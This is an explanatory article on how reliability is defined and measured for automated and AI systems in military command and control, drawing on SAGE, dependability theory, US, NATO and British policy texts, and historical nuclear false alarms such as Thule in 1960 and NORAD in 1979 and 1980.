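# Reliability of automated systems in real-time command and control

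## What does real-time command and control ask of a machine?

Command and control is the exercise of authority over military forces, together with the people, procedures and equipment commanders use to exercise it. Since the 1950s armed forces have used computers to warn of attack, track aircraft, steer interceptors and, more recently, propose targets and plan strikes. The people in charge often have minutes to decide, and sometimes seconds. Engineers and officers have argued for decades about how far they can rely on machines under those conditions.

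*Command and Control* (2025), the U.S. Air Force's current doctrine, centers on a commander, a designated person who continuously repeats a cycle of trying to understand a situation, picturing a way through it, deciding and giving direction. Equipment is only one part of the system around the commander, along with staff, buildings, communications and procedures. The Air Force also uses the word "control" only for authority, so it describes the crew of a radar aircraft that directs fighters as managing the battle, not exercising control. By the same reasoning, a computer that steers an interceptor directs it but has no authority over it.

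Much of the computing in command and control is decision support, in which a system gathers, sorts or interprets information, or recommends an action, and a person decides. Examples include a screen that labels aircraft for an officer and a program that ranks targets. A computer that launches an interceptor without waiting for a person to decide is not decision support.

Many of these machines are also real-time systems, which *Strategic Directions in Real-Time and Embedded Systems* (Stankovic et al., 1996) defines as systems whose correctness depends on when results arrive as well as on what they are. Speed alone is not enough, as an example in *Real-Time Computing* (Shin and Ramanathan, 1994) shows. Six tasks run on two processors, and one task must finish by time 16 and another by time 31. One schedule finishes all six by time 26 but misses the deadline at 16. Another takes until time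 31 but meets both deadlines, so only the slower schedule is acceptable. Engineers want predictability, which means being able to show during design that the system will meet its deadlines under certain assumptions, such as a limit on the number of simultaneous faults.

A deadline is hard if a late answer is useless, and soft if a late answer merely loses value. Antilock brakes have a hard deadline because the car may spin unless the computer acts soon after a wheel locks, and the right command a few seconds later is useless. A report on fuel stocks at an airbase has a soft deadline. Usage varies, and Shin and Ramanathan reserve "hard" for deadlines that can cause catastrophe if missed, calling a deadline "firm" when a late answer is useless but does no great harm. In air defence the difference seldom matters, since a late interception is useless and may well mean catastrophe.

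### One engagement, function by function

An air-defence engagement, from the first radar echo to the check on whether the shot worked, breaks down into seven functions.

| Function | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Radar echoes | A report of an object's position at one moment |
| Track | Successive position reports, often from several radars | A path with speed and heading, and a forecast of the next position |
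| Identify | The track, filed flight plans, reports from neighbouring centres | A label: friendly, hostile or unknown |
| Judge the threat | Hostile and unknown tracks, the location of whatever needs defending | An order of urgency |
| Assign a weapon | The most urgent tracks, the state of aircraft and missile batteries, the weather | A pairing of weapon and target |
| Fire | The pairing, and authority to carry it out | A launched missile or aircraft, with steering data |
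| Assess | Reports from pilots or radars | A finding that the target is gone, or that it needs another shot |

Real systems combine some of these steps or run them in parallel, but the order still matters because each step uses the results of earlier ones. If tracking mistakenly shows two aircraft as one path on the screen, the officer who identifies that path works from wrong information, however careful he or she is.

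The time allowed for all this depends on the target. Shin and Ramanathan give the example of a missile defence system whose interceptor must destroy an incoming missile within 15 seconds of detection. The system has 0.2 seconds to identify the object, 5 seconds from detection to commit an interceptor, and another 0.5 seconds to launch it. If every step uses its full allowance, the interceptor launches at 5.5 seconds and has 9.5 seconds to reach and destroy the missile. Each of these limits sets limits for smaller tasks inside the computer, which in turn set limits for still smaller ones.

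The example allows two-tenths of a second for identification, roughly the time a person needs to react to a flash of light, so no operator can do it. Judging the threat and choosing the weapon can together take up to 4.8 seconds, which may be long enough for an operator to veto the decision but hardly long enough for a second opinion. If the interceptor misses, any further shot must fit into what remains of the 15 seconds.

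### The time budget of nuclear warning

Nuclear warning allows more time, but far more must be done in it. According to *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War* (Borning, 1987), an intercontinental ballistic missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Satellites can detect the heat of its engine seconds after launch, and computers turn the raw signals into usable data within minutes. American radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain can detect the missile within 15 minutes of launch. Officers then have about 15 minutes to assess the warning, confer, reach the president, obtain a decision and pass orders to the forces.

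Other missiles leave less time to respond. Carter (1985), in *The Command and Control of Nuclear War*, says a missile launched from a submarine just off the American coast would arrive in 10 minutes. Borning says Soviet leaders would have had 12 minutes or less against the Pershing II, an American missile that NATO deployed in Western Europe in the 1980s.

The procedures that Borning describes at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which ran the warning system, called for an independent system to confirm an attack, for example radar after satellite, on the reasoning that two such different sensors would very rarely raise the same false report at the same moment. But waiting for the radar uses up half the flight time.

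A missile's flight time is fixed by physics, but the deadline for deciding how to respond depends on policy. A country that is prepared to absorb a strike and retaliate afterwards can wait to see whether warheads explode before concluding that the attack is real. A country that plans to fire its own missiles before the incoming warheads land, a strategy called launch-on-warning, must detect the attack, decide how to respond and launch within the flight time. Some deadlines remain under either policy because, as Carter points out, bombers and airborne command posts need immediate warning to get off the ground.

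### Why computers came in: SAGE

Borning thought it "quite impossible" to run nuclear forces without computers, because the short warning times left no other way to analyse the data and control the communications. The same argument had been accepted in air defence more than thirty years earlier.

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, and the American public soon learned that it also had aircraft able to reach the United States over the Arctic. According to MIT Lincoln Laboratory's history of the response, a committee led by the physicist George Valley found the weak point in the defences. A radar cannot detect what is below its horizon, so a low-flying bomber could pass between widely spaced stations. The committee proposed placing radars close together, but people or machines would then have to combine all their signals while the aircraft were still in the air. A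 speaker in *SAGE Talk Transcript*, a briefing from the period, described the fear that in a mass raid fast bombers "could be in on us before we could determine their tracks".

When Valley called computer manufacturers to ask about a machine for the job, they thought he was a crackpot. He found one, Whirlwind, at MIT itself. Engineers had begun building it for a flight simulator, and its sponsor was about to abandon it. In September 1950 an aircraft flew past a radar, a telephone line carried the signal to Whirlwind, and the result appeared on the computer's monitor. This work led to SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment. Its first operational computer went into service in New Jersey on 1 July 1958, and the full network had 24 direction centres, each responsible for its own sector.

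*Sage*, by Everett, Zraket and Benington, who worked on the system, describes how a centre's computer ran each air-defence routine at least once a minute, and many of them every few seconds, in step with a clock. When traffic was light, the computer waited for the next tick. It could produce guidance for weapons and answer operators' requests within seconds, but new data might take several minutes to work through the whole system.

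The "semi" in the name was deliberate. The computer tracked aircraft and guided weapons, but more than a hundred officers and airmen also worked in each centre, most of them at consoles. The designers left identifying aircraft and committing weapons to these people, as matters of tactical judgment. The same machine therefore provided decision support when an officer had to identify an aircraft and automatic control when an interceptor needed steering.

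If the computer stopped, the sector had no air defence, so each centre had two identical machines. The active one sent changes in the air picture to the standby several times a minute so that the standby would have current aircraft positions if it had to take over. The equipment could change over in a few seconds. Lincoln Laboratory puts the time when both machines were down for maintenance at 0.043 per cent, or 3.77 hours in an average year, which was remarkably low for equipment built from tens of thousands of vacuum tubes. However, that figure doesn't measure whether the tracks on the screens were right. The Computer History Museum notes in *A SAGE Defense* that by 1963, when the network was complete, the main threat had shifted from aircraft to missiles.

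### Faults, false alarms and misses

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes between failures, errors and faults. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. For example, if a weak battery makes an alarm clock run twenty minutes slow, the weak battery is the fault and the wrong time is the error. The failure occurs when the alarm rings at 7:20 for someone who had to be up at 7:00. If the alarm is off, the same error might never cause a failure.

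The clock also fails in the way that matters most for real-time systems. It rings as it should, only late.

A warning system went through all three stages on 3 June 1980. Displays at Strategic Air Command, which had charge of American bombers and land-based missiles, showed submarine-launched missiles on their way. NORAD, which received the sensor data, had no sign of any. Borning reports that investigators eventually traced the false warning to one failed chip in a computer that passed results from NORAD to the other command posts. The computer tested the lines by constantly sending filler messages in the same form as a real attack message, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip broke (the fault), random digits replaced the zeros (the error), and the displays showed incoming missiles (the failure).

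The designers had also created an older fault by giving test messages the form of attack messages and leaving out the standard checks for corrupted data. Avižienis and colleagues call such a fault dormant because it has no effect until some event activates it. They also point out that a component's failure is a fault in the larger system that contains it, so the same event can be called a failure or a fault depending on where one draws the boundary.

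The June 1980 alert was a false alarm, a report of a threat that does not exist. The opposite error is a miss, a failure to report a real threat. With a given sensor, reducing one usually increases the other. A more sensitive smoke detector, for example, will miss fewer fires but go off over burnt toast more often.

Nuclear forces face a version of this tension. Carter describes a duty of negative control ("Do not shoot until told") and one of positive control ("But respond reliably to authentic orders"). A safeguard that serves one can interfere with the other, especially when both must be met within ten minutes.

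### Three things at issue

Good performance is hard to define. SAGE's engineers could count the hours in which both computers were down, but such a count would not have included the June 1980 failure, when the equipment kept running and sent out false numbers. *The World Wide Military Command and Control System* (Pearson, 2000), a history of the American global network, records that defence planners came to describe a reliable system as one that performs acceptably with imperfect information under severe time constraints. Pearson found that such terms, without agreed definitions, gave little help in deciding whether the network worked.

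Time limits also affect which functions machines perform. The designers of SAGE in the 1950s left identification to people because it required judgment. When a missile leaves only 0.2 seconds for identification, people cannot do it, so a machine has to perform the function those designers thought least suited to one.

Someone also has to answer for failure. Engineers had chosen the message format and omitted the checks before a chip failed in June 1980, and a duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines because of what the screens showed. Officers cancelled the alert after three minutes and 12 seconds, nearly a third of the flight time that Carter gives for a missile from a submarine close offshore. If the outcome had been worse, the commander would have held the authority without having designed the message.

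## What does "reliable" mean for such a machine?

Engineers define reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. Most people who write about military computers accept roughly this definition, but they disagree about who sets the requirement, which conditions count and how long the machine has to keep working. The same machine can therefore seem excellent or unfit for service, depending on the interpretation.

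### Failures over time

The oldest measures come from equipment that runs until it breaks. R(t) stands for the probability that a machine runs from time zero to time t without a failure. If failures come at a constant average rate λ, then

R(t) = exp(−λt)

If the failure rate λ is constant, a machine that has survived so far faces the same small risk of failing in the next minute as a new one. To get through a watch, it has to survive every minute, and multiplying the chances of surviving each minute gives the exponential. The mean time to failure is 1/λ.

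Availability is the share of time in which the machine is ready for use:

availability = uptime / (uptime + downtime)

*Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* (2025), by a European Defence Agency working group, expresses the same ratio using averages, as mean time to failure divided by the sum of mean time to failure and mean time to recovery.

Suppose a tracking computer fails once per 1,000 hours on average and takes an hour to repair. Its availability is 1,000/1,001, or 99.9 per cent. Its reliability over a 100-hour watch, the probability that it runs throughout without failing, is R(100) = exp(−0.1), or about 0.905, which leaves a 9.5 per cent chance of at least one failure.

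Availability also doesn't show how often a computer fails or how long each failure lasts. A computer that fails every ten hours and restarts in 36 seconds is 99.9 per cent available too, but it will almost certainly fail during the watch. A computer that fails once in 10,000 hours and stays down for ten hours has the same availability, but only a 1 per cent risk of failing during the watch. Losing the picture for 36 seconds may not matter much to an officer following bombers across the Arctic, but it is more than twice the length of the entire missile engagement in Shin and Ramanathan's example. Lincoln Laboratory's figure for SAGE, 3.77 hours a year with both computers down, has the same limitation, since it could mean a single outage or about 450 half-minute interruptions.

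The exponential formula suits electronic parts in the middle of their lives. Software is different because it doesn't wear out. Littlewood and Strigini (2000), in *Software Reliability and Dependability*, describe it as pure design, so that every software failure comes from a design mistake. A program that fails on a particular input, in a particular state and with particular timing, will fail whenever those conditions recur until someone removes the fault. Littlewood and Strigini still use probability because nobody knows which inputs will trigger the remaining faults, or when those inputs will arrive.

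A program's failure rate depends on both the program and the inputs it receives. A tracking program that has run for ten years in peacetime has processed airliners and exercises. When a war starts, the inputs change, and the failure rate may change the same day even if nobody alters the code. Engineers also cannot assume that a program will handle one input correctly because it handled a similar one, as they can assume that a bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a clean record in one setting usually does not justify claims about a program's reliability in another, even a similar one.

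### Failures per demand, and late answers

An interceptor battery may stand idle for months and then have to work at once. For such equipment, the probability of failure on demand, the chance that the system fails when someone calls on it, is much more useful than the number of failures per hour. Course notes from Central Connecticut State University recommend this measure for systems that receive intermittent and fairly rare requests, and a failure rate for systems that handle many similar requests in a short time.

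Reliability requirements can look further apart than they are when one is stated per hour and the other per demand. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour for airliner flight controls, and of 10⁻⁴ failures per demand for some systems that shut down nuclear reactors. If a reactor needs its shutdown system once a year, 10⁻⁴ per demand is about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour. The reactor limit is then about ten times looser than the airliner limit, although the original figures differ by a factor of a hundred thousand.

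A warning system needs two measures of reliability. False alarms can happen at any time, so it makes sense to count them per year. The system can miss an attack only when there is one, so the chance of a miss has to be given per attack. A low figure for one doesn't imply a low figure for the other.

Commanders tend to think in terms of missions, and CSIAC, a US military information centre for software and cybersecurity, describes the reliability of a military system as its ability to complete a specific mission without failure. This is a demanding measure because every step of the mission has to work. If each of the seven functions in an air-defence engagement works 99 per cent of the time, and failures are independent, the whole engagement succeeds about 93 per cent of the time. Against a raid of 20 aircraft, the chance that all 20 engagements succeed is about 24 per cent. In practice, software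 that mishandles one aircraft will probably mishandle the next of the same type, so failures come in clusters. Compared with independent failures, this makes it more likely that all 20 engagements succeed, but also more likely that many of them fail.

These measures are incomplete for a real-time system unless they count late answers as failures. Avižienis and colleagues separate content failures, in which the information is wrong, from timing failures, in which it comes too early or too late. A test report may give the two separately, for example 99 per cent of answers correct and 95 per cent on time. The share both correct and on time is then between 94 and 95 per cent, depending on how many of the wrong answers were also late. But these percentages are averages over the whole test, and computers run late when they have many tracks to process, as they do during a large raid. The useful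 figure is the share of answers both correct and on time at the heaviest load the system is supposed to carry.

### Why one accuracy figure misleads

Suppose an identification program sorts 1,000 tracks, of which 10 are hostile. It is 99 per cent accurate on both kinds, meaning that it flags 99 per cent of hostile tracks and clears 99 per cent of friendly ones. On average the result looks like this:

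| | Tracks | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Friendly | 990 | 9.9 | 980.1 |

Half of the alarms are false. The program makes mistakes on only 1 per cent of friendly tracks, but there are 99 times as many friendly tracks as hostile ones. In general, if p is the share of tracks that are hostile, s the chance that the program flags a hostile track and f the chance that it flags a friendly one, then

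share of alarms that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

The share of alarms that are false depends heavily on p, the proportion of tracks that are hostile, which has nothing to do with the quality of the program. If one track in 1,000 is hostile, about 91 per cent of the alarms are false, compared with only 1 per cent if 500 are hostile. A manufacturer that honestly tests the program on equal numbers of hostile and friendly tracks will therefore see almost no false alarms, while a crew that uses it in peacetime will see mostly false alarms.

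Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. A program that labels every track friendly misses every attacker but still gets 990 of the 1,000 tracks right, which gives it the same 99 per cent score as the program in the table. The European Defence Agency group cautions that accuracy may be suitable for well-balanced data but is a poor measure when one class is rare. It suggests other measures such as precision, which here is the share of alarms that are real.

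For only one in ten alarms to be false in this example, the program would have to clear 99.89 per cent of friendly tracks while still flagging 99 per cent of hostile ones. A buyer therefore needs at least the rate of each kind of error and an honest estimate of how many hostile tracks to expect. Even then, the error rates don't reflect how serious each error is, because a false label counts once whether it leads to a radio call or a missile launch.

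### Dependability

Engineers use a wider term, dependability, for much of what these measures leave out. Avižienis and colleagues' original definition is the ability to deliver service "that can justifiably be trusted". The trust must be justified, so a system that has worked so far by luck does not qualify. Their alternative definition, which serves as a test, is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable.

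They break dependability down into five attributes, each of which has a plain meaning for an air-defence centre.

- Availability is readiness for correct service, so that the system is up when the raid begins.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service, so that it keeps working until the raid is over.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and surroundings, such as a missile fired at an airliner.
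- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, for example to the code or to the stored flight plans.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

Improving one attribute can make another worse. A battery with its launchers locked is very safe but useless. Stopping the machine whenever it detects an internal error protects friendly aircraft but reduces availability. In a warning system, stopping is also dangerous because silence normally means that nothing is coming. If the officers don't notice that the machine has halted, they can miss an attack.

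Someone has to decide what "acceptable" covers in the alternative definition. Avižienis and colleagues suggest ranking failures by severity and setting a maximum probability for each rank. The lowest rank is minor failures, whose harm is about equal to the benefit of correct service. The highest is catastrophic failures, whose harm is orders of magnitude greater than that benefit or beyond comparison with it. The ranks and probabilities vary with the application, so an identification program might be dependable enough to sort traffic for an officer but not nearly enough to fire based on its own labels.

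Avižienis and colleagues also judge failure by what the system is for, so a system can fail even when its written specification permits what it did. Borning similarly extends "reliability" to cover mistakes in the specification.

The vocabulary is not settled. In *ISO 25010*, an international standard for software quality, availability is part of reliability, while Avižienis and colleagues place the two side by side under dependability. The European Defence Agency group uses another standard's definition of dependability, the ability to perform "as and when required", which includes time. In a contract that promises "reliability" without naming a standard, the word could have any of these meanings.

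### The operating domain

Every definition so far states or implies "under given conditions". Engineers need to write down those conditions for a trained AI system, because they did not program its behaviour line by line and cannot tell by inspecting it where it will stop working. The operating domain is the set of conditions for which a system was designed and tested. For a program that identifies aircraft, it might include the types of aircraft, their speeds and heights, the radars that supply the data, the weather, and the maximum level of signal jamming.

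A reliability figure applies only inside the machine's domain. If a new tactic puts 100 of 1,000 tracks outside it, the figure of 99 per cent covers only the other 900. A machine's surroundings mostly change by accident in civilian life, but in war an opponent has strong reason to push it out of its domain, by flying lower than any aircraft in the training data or sending decoys unlike anything in that data.

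A system's makers may be tempted to define its domain narrowly, because reliability is easier to show in a narrow domain. After a failure, they can also often find some way in which conditions differed from those listed. The usual remedy is a separate requirement for robustness, which covers how the system behaves outside the listed conditions. The European Defence Agency group includes much of this in its measures of reliability. It would test a system on data like those used in training, then on data with some variation, and check whether the system can recognise data that are very different. It would also test how well the system estimates its own confidence and how it copes with inputs that an adversary has altered.

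Recognising unfamiliar data may be the most valuable of these abilities in command and control. An identification program that marks a strange track as unknown alerts an officer to the problem while there may still be time to act, whereas labelling the track friendly with 97 per cent confidence hides the problem from the officer.

### The American and NATO texts

Governments have written their own definitions of "reliable", and small differences in wording change what a supplier would have to show. In 2020, the US Department of Defense published the earliest of the main texts, *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*. Under the heading "Reliable", the department said that its AI would have "explicit, well-defined uses", and that it would test each system's safety, security and effectiveness within those uses throughout the system's life.

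This principle requires testing but sets no level of performance that the system has to reach. A program that flagged only half of all hostile tracks could satisfy the wording if the department had defined its use and tested it properly. But the principle ties every claim of reliability to a stated purpose, which rules out calling a system reliable in general.

NATO adopted almost the same sentence in 2021, with two changes. The first was to replace "effectiveness" with "robustness" in the list of what must be tested, alongside safety and security. Read strictly, the American text is about whether the system works for its purpose, while the NATO text is about whether it holds up under disturbance. NATO also added certification by NATO or national bodies, and so a judge other than the developer, which the American sentence lacks.

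Both texts assume that someone can list the uses in advance, which was easier in 2020 than it is now. NATO kept the principle in its revised 2024 strategy but observed that the newest AI models serve many purposes, unlike narrow systems built for specific tasks. An officer can ask the same language model to summarise a report, compare two plans or rank targets within an hour. Each of these could be a well-defined use with its own tests, but then each use needs its own approval, and approving the model as a whole means little.

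It is unclear whether the American principle still applies. The Pentagon now keeps the announcement in a historical collection on its website, with a warning that some of its contents may be out of date. Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 contains nothing on ethical use and presents the idea of AI responsibility as suspect, but neither this nor the archiving amounts to a repeal.

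The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, contains the newest American definitions. It defines four terms, whereas the 2020 principle had one, and it also orders agencies to field AI faster.

The White House defines reliability as the ability "to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions". This is nearly word for word the definition in an international standard that NIST, the American standards institute, quotes in its guidance on AI risk. The White House left out the standard's phrase "for a given time interval". The omission may be accidental, but without an interval nobody can calculate R(t), the probability that a system runs without failure for a time t. A computer that runs for an hour without failing and one that runs for a year would both meet the White House definition.

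The American memorandum defines robustness as the ability to maintain "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, but it does not specify the level. The European Defence Agency group defines it as maintaining the intended performance under any circumstances, which no machine could do. A machine could meet the American definition, but perhaps too easily, because even a very low level of performance would satisfy it.

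Steerability is the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues given objectives. Engineers of older systems had little need for the word. SAGE's programmers wrote its tracking routine and could change its behaviour by changing the routine. Developers of a trained model influence its behaviour indirectly, through training and instructions, and may not get quite the behaviour they wanted.

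Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct them as needed. The comparable 2020 principle, "Governable", was more specific because it required the ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Both are difficult to apply to a real-time system because people may not have time to intervene. If a program has 0.2 seconds to identify a missile, nobody can monitor and correct that decision, but people can set limits beforehand or switch the system off before the next missile.

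The memorandum requires agencies to assure that the AI they adopt is "designed to be" reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A requirement about design is weaker than one about demonstrated behaviour, but the same paragraph also requires testing to assure confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability and interoperability. That list resembles the attributes of dependability but omits maintainability and safety. The Pentagon and NATO both mention safety first in their sentences on reliability. The White House also requires that no company or adversary be able to disable or degrade a system on which American forces depend, or to change it materially without the government's knowledge and approval. This requirement protects availability and integrity, and it treats a supplier's power to switch the system off as a possible cause of failure.

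### Britain's JSP 936

British policy is far more detailed. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2024 directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence*, known as JSP 936, covers everything from targeting software to some personnel systems. A cover note calls it in many ways an "aiming point", because many of the tools for carrying it out are still in development.

The ministry says it uses "reliability" in the broadest sense. A system must be reliable in the narrower sense of operating correctly, robust to inputs outside its intended design, and secure. Operating correctly means that the system's behaviour achieves the intended outcomes "within acceptable performance criteria", even if its outputs are not entirely predictable. The American definition has "without failure" instead. On a literal reading, a program that mislabels one track in a hundred fails the American definition but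 may pass the British one, provided someone with the authority to do so has accepted that error rate.

The ministry acknowledges that AI, like ordinary software, cannot be expected to be reliable outside its operating domain, which the British call the operational design domain. Even inside the domain, nobody can guarantee that it will be free of error. The directive therefore sets requirements for managing the errors that will still happen. Project teams must define the operating domain and explain it to operators and to the people who own the risk. They must limit the system's behaviour, for example by place, time or function. They must also set performance targets and show that the system meets them, with a degree of confidence that matches the risk. During use, someone must keep checking that conditions are still within the domain and that performance is still acceptable.

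Before the armed forces use a civilian robot or autonomous vehicle that contains AI, the team has to identify the "military delta", the difference between the conditions the machine was built for and those of military use. The team also has to test how far performance drops as a result.

For inputs outside the domain, the UK Ministry of Defence asks for an "appropriate response" and a demonstration of safe behaviour. This is a more modest requirement than maintaining performance, and easier to test. Designers must still make the hard choice of whether a system should "fail safe" or "fail operational", which the directive mentions but does not settle. An air-defence battery that stops firing when its data stop making sense no longer endangers airliners, but it leaves whatever it was defending exposed.

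The ministry accepts that people may be unable to explain a particular output of a trained system, but argues that they can still understand the overall level of risk. It also says that some systems can tolerate incorrect outputs as long as the overall result is acceptable. This is sensible for a tracker that updates every few seconds, where the next report corrects the last. It is much less reassuring for nuclear warning, where one wrong output could matter more than all the correct ones before it. The directive allows for such cases by forbidding the use of AI where the difficulty of assuring it presents too much risk.

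None of these official American, NATO or British accounts of reliability includes a deadline. A buyer can add one by defining "as required" to include it or by writing it into the performance targets. Otherwise, a system that always produces the right output too late could still qualify as reliable.

### Absolute and comparative targets

Some reliability requirements are absolute, such as a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour or a demand that a program flag 99 per cent of hostile tracks. JSP 936 also allows a comparative standard. Where an AI system replaces or supplements an existing method whose performance targets are acceptable, it may be appropriate to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent". The existing method may be software, human judgment or a mixture. In a related passage on assurance, the ministry says that if people used to plan a vehicle's route, for example,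 the risk of failure should be no greater when AI does it.

There is a good case for comparing the machine with the people it would replace. Absolute targets for a task like identifying aircraft are partly guesswork, and a strict one can rule out a machine that makes fewer mistakes than the tired officer now doing the job. A comparison also requires an armed force to measure how well its people perform, which it may never have done.

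The comparison is difficult because the directive does not define "globally". The natural reading is that a system may do worse in some respects if it does at least as well overall. Suppose that officers make 30 errors on 1,000 tracks. In 28 of them, they list a friendly aircraft as unknown for a few minutes, and in the other two they miss an attacker, which is the kind of error that gets people killed. A program makes only 15 errors on the same tracks, but five are missed attackers. Whether the program is at least equivalent depends on how much weight each kind of error is given, which the directive's wording does not specify.

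Officers in 24 direction centres have different habits and will seldom all err in the same way on the same night, but 24 copies of one program will all make the same mistake if they receive the same kind of input. A program with the same average error rate as the officers can therefore have a much higher risk of failing at every centre at once. If it handles ten times as many tracks at that error rate, it will also make ten times as many errors.

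Some functions have no useful human baseline. For example, almost any machine would be "no worse than people" at identifying a missile in 0.2 seconds. For these functions, only an absolute target is meaningful, unless an older automatic system can serve as the baseline. The ministry seems to recognise the limits of the standard, as it says only that equivalence "may be appropriate".

These definitions and targets reduce to four standards, which need different assessors. A program can meet its specification on the test range and still leave its operating domain on the first day of a war. It can also perform better than the officers it replaced and still shoot down the wrong aircraft.

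| Standard | What it requires | Who could judge it | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets the specification | Outputs and response times match the written requirements | Test engineers, preferably from a team separate from the developers | Needs that nobody wrote down |
| Stays within its operating domain | Present conditions match those of design and testing | Test staff before use; operators and monitoring software during use | Errors inside the domain |
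| Does no worse than people | Errors are no more frequent or harmful than those of the staff it replaces | A trials team that gives people and machine the same cases under the same time limits | Whether the people were good enough, and tasks too fast for them |
| Produces the outcome intended | The threat is stopped and nobody else is harmed | The commander who set the aim and, after a failure, independent investigators | Luck, good or bad; the answer often comes only afterwards |

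## Can a system do what was specified and still fail?

Borning argued in 1987 that a reliable system must keep running and also do what its makers intended, or even what they "should have intended" had they known more. This definition is broader than the usual engineering one because it allows for the requirement itself to be wrong. A warning computer could meet every line of its specification, the written statement of what it must do and under which conditions, and still be unreliable in Borning's sense if that statement left something out.

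Borning considered specification the hardest problem in building software for command and control. Good programming methods reduce the mistakes people make in turning a specification into a program, but they don't reveal events that nobody thought of. Engineers can prove mathematically, for example, that a specification does not contradict itself or that it gives an action for every input on a list, but they cannot prove that the list is complete.

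### What a proof of correctness proves

*The Limits of Correctness* (Smith, 1985) explains why a system can do what was specified and still fail. Brian Cantwell Smith, a computer scientist at Xerox and a philosopher at Stanford, was writing about program verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification. Designers begin with a model, a simplified picture of the part of the world the system will deal with. The designers of some traffic lights, for instance, assumed that every vehicle contains enough metal to trigger a detector under the road, so the lights sometimes fail to detect cyclists. Every model leaves things out, because a complete one would be too complicated to use.

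Programmers write both the specification and the program in terms of a model of the world. A proof of correctness shows that the program meets its specification, but not that the model fits the world. Smith held that nobody had a theory of how models correspond to the world.

Smith's simplest example is a program that splits a number C into two factors, where the specification requires only that A × B = C. A program that always returns 1 and C provably satisfies it. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14, although the programmer wanted 2 and 7. If the programmer then adds that neither answer may be 1, the program returns −1 and −14. Ordinary products have the same problem. Someone ordering a refrigerator might specify its temperature, power consumption and price, but would hardly think to forbid it from throwing projectiles when the door opens. A human supplier fills such gaps with common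 sense, which Smith said computer programs lacked.

Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call a proof that a program meets its specification a proof of correctness. He preferred the term "relative consistency", and Borning adopted much the same phrase. In 1985 engineers could verify programs of only a few hundred lines, but Smith's argument applies to programs of any length.

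Simulation has a similar weakness. If the designers build a mock attack from the same model as the program, whatever they left out of the model will be missing from the test too. Both men put more trust in long use under real conditions. Borning pointed out that this is impossible for much of nuclear command and control, since nobody can responsibly create a series of international crises to test the computers.

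### The moon over Thule

In November 1957, weeks after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, the U.S. Air Force issued its requirement for a Ballistic Missile Early Warning System. Ray's official *History of BMEWS 1957-1964* records that the network was to aim for 100 per cent reliability and reject false alarms from meteors and atmospheric phenomena. The Air Force apparently had not considered that the moon could also cause false alarms.

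The first station, at Thule in Greenland, began initial operations on 1 October 1960. Its radars swept the sky with two fans of pulses, one at 3.5 degrees above the horizontal and the other at 7. Four days later the moon rose into the lower fan, and the alarm at NORAD went to level five, the highest. About 20 minutes later the moon reached the upper fan.

A radar measures distance by how long an echo takes to return. An echo from 2,500 nautical miles, the estimated range of these radars, takes about 0.03 seconds. The moon's echo took 2.6 seconds, and the radar had sent out many more pulses by then. A late echo of an old pulse can look like a prompt echo of a new one. According to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*, the signals looked exactly as reflections from much nearer missiles might have looked.

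Borning reports that the system put the certainty of a massive attack at 99.9 per cent. If the designers had not considered the moon, that percentage could not allow for it.

Ray says that NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because the warning system did not go on to predict where missiles would land. Smith gives other reasons for doubt: the system was new, international tension was not especially high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. Time describes a much more frantic night, with bombers poised on runways. The missing predictions were evidence from the warning system itself, but it was luck that Khrushchev was in New York at the time.

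The cause was a gap in the specification, not a failed component. Time concluded that the radars had met every specification and on this occasion "worked too well". The Air Force's decision to postpone Thule's tracking radar to stay within its budget may also have contributed. One of that radar's functions was to reduce false alarms, though Ray doesn't say whether it would have recognised the moon.

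Engineers then blocked the moon's echoes from reaching the computer. Maintenance equipment and vehicles near the radar reflectors caused the next false alarms. Satellites and their fragments then set off alarms in both fans, and engineers installed a remedy in July 1961. Engineers dealt with each cause only after it had produced false alarms.

### Test data on the live system

In November 1979 NORAD planned to test new warning software by simulating a world war on an off-line backup system, according to the U.S. Space Force. On 9 November the simulated attack appeared on the live displays instead. The screens showed 1,400 Soviet missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. Borning says human error had connected the test computer to the operational system, while Smith says the computer holding the simulation went into service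 automatically when the main machine had a problem.

Defense Secretary Harold Brown described the next few minutes in a memorandum to President Carter, which a White House aide forwarded with a covering note (Odom, 1979, *NORAD False Alarm*). NORAD's computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as designed. The staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, so they began the procedures for a mass raid.

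But Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon also received some data directly from the sensors, and within a minute officers there noticed contradictions. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars and satellites were working normally and had detected none. The officers concluded in less than six minutes that there was no attack, although the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. By then ten fighters had taken off, but the nuclear forces had stayed at their normal level of alert.

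Brown told Carter that "the systems worked as designed". This was true of the computers, which processed the data they received, and of the direct sensor links and the people who compared them with the display. But someone had used the live system outside its stated conditions by feeding it simulated data. The design also had a gap, because nothing on the display immediately identified the data as an exercise.

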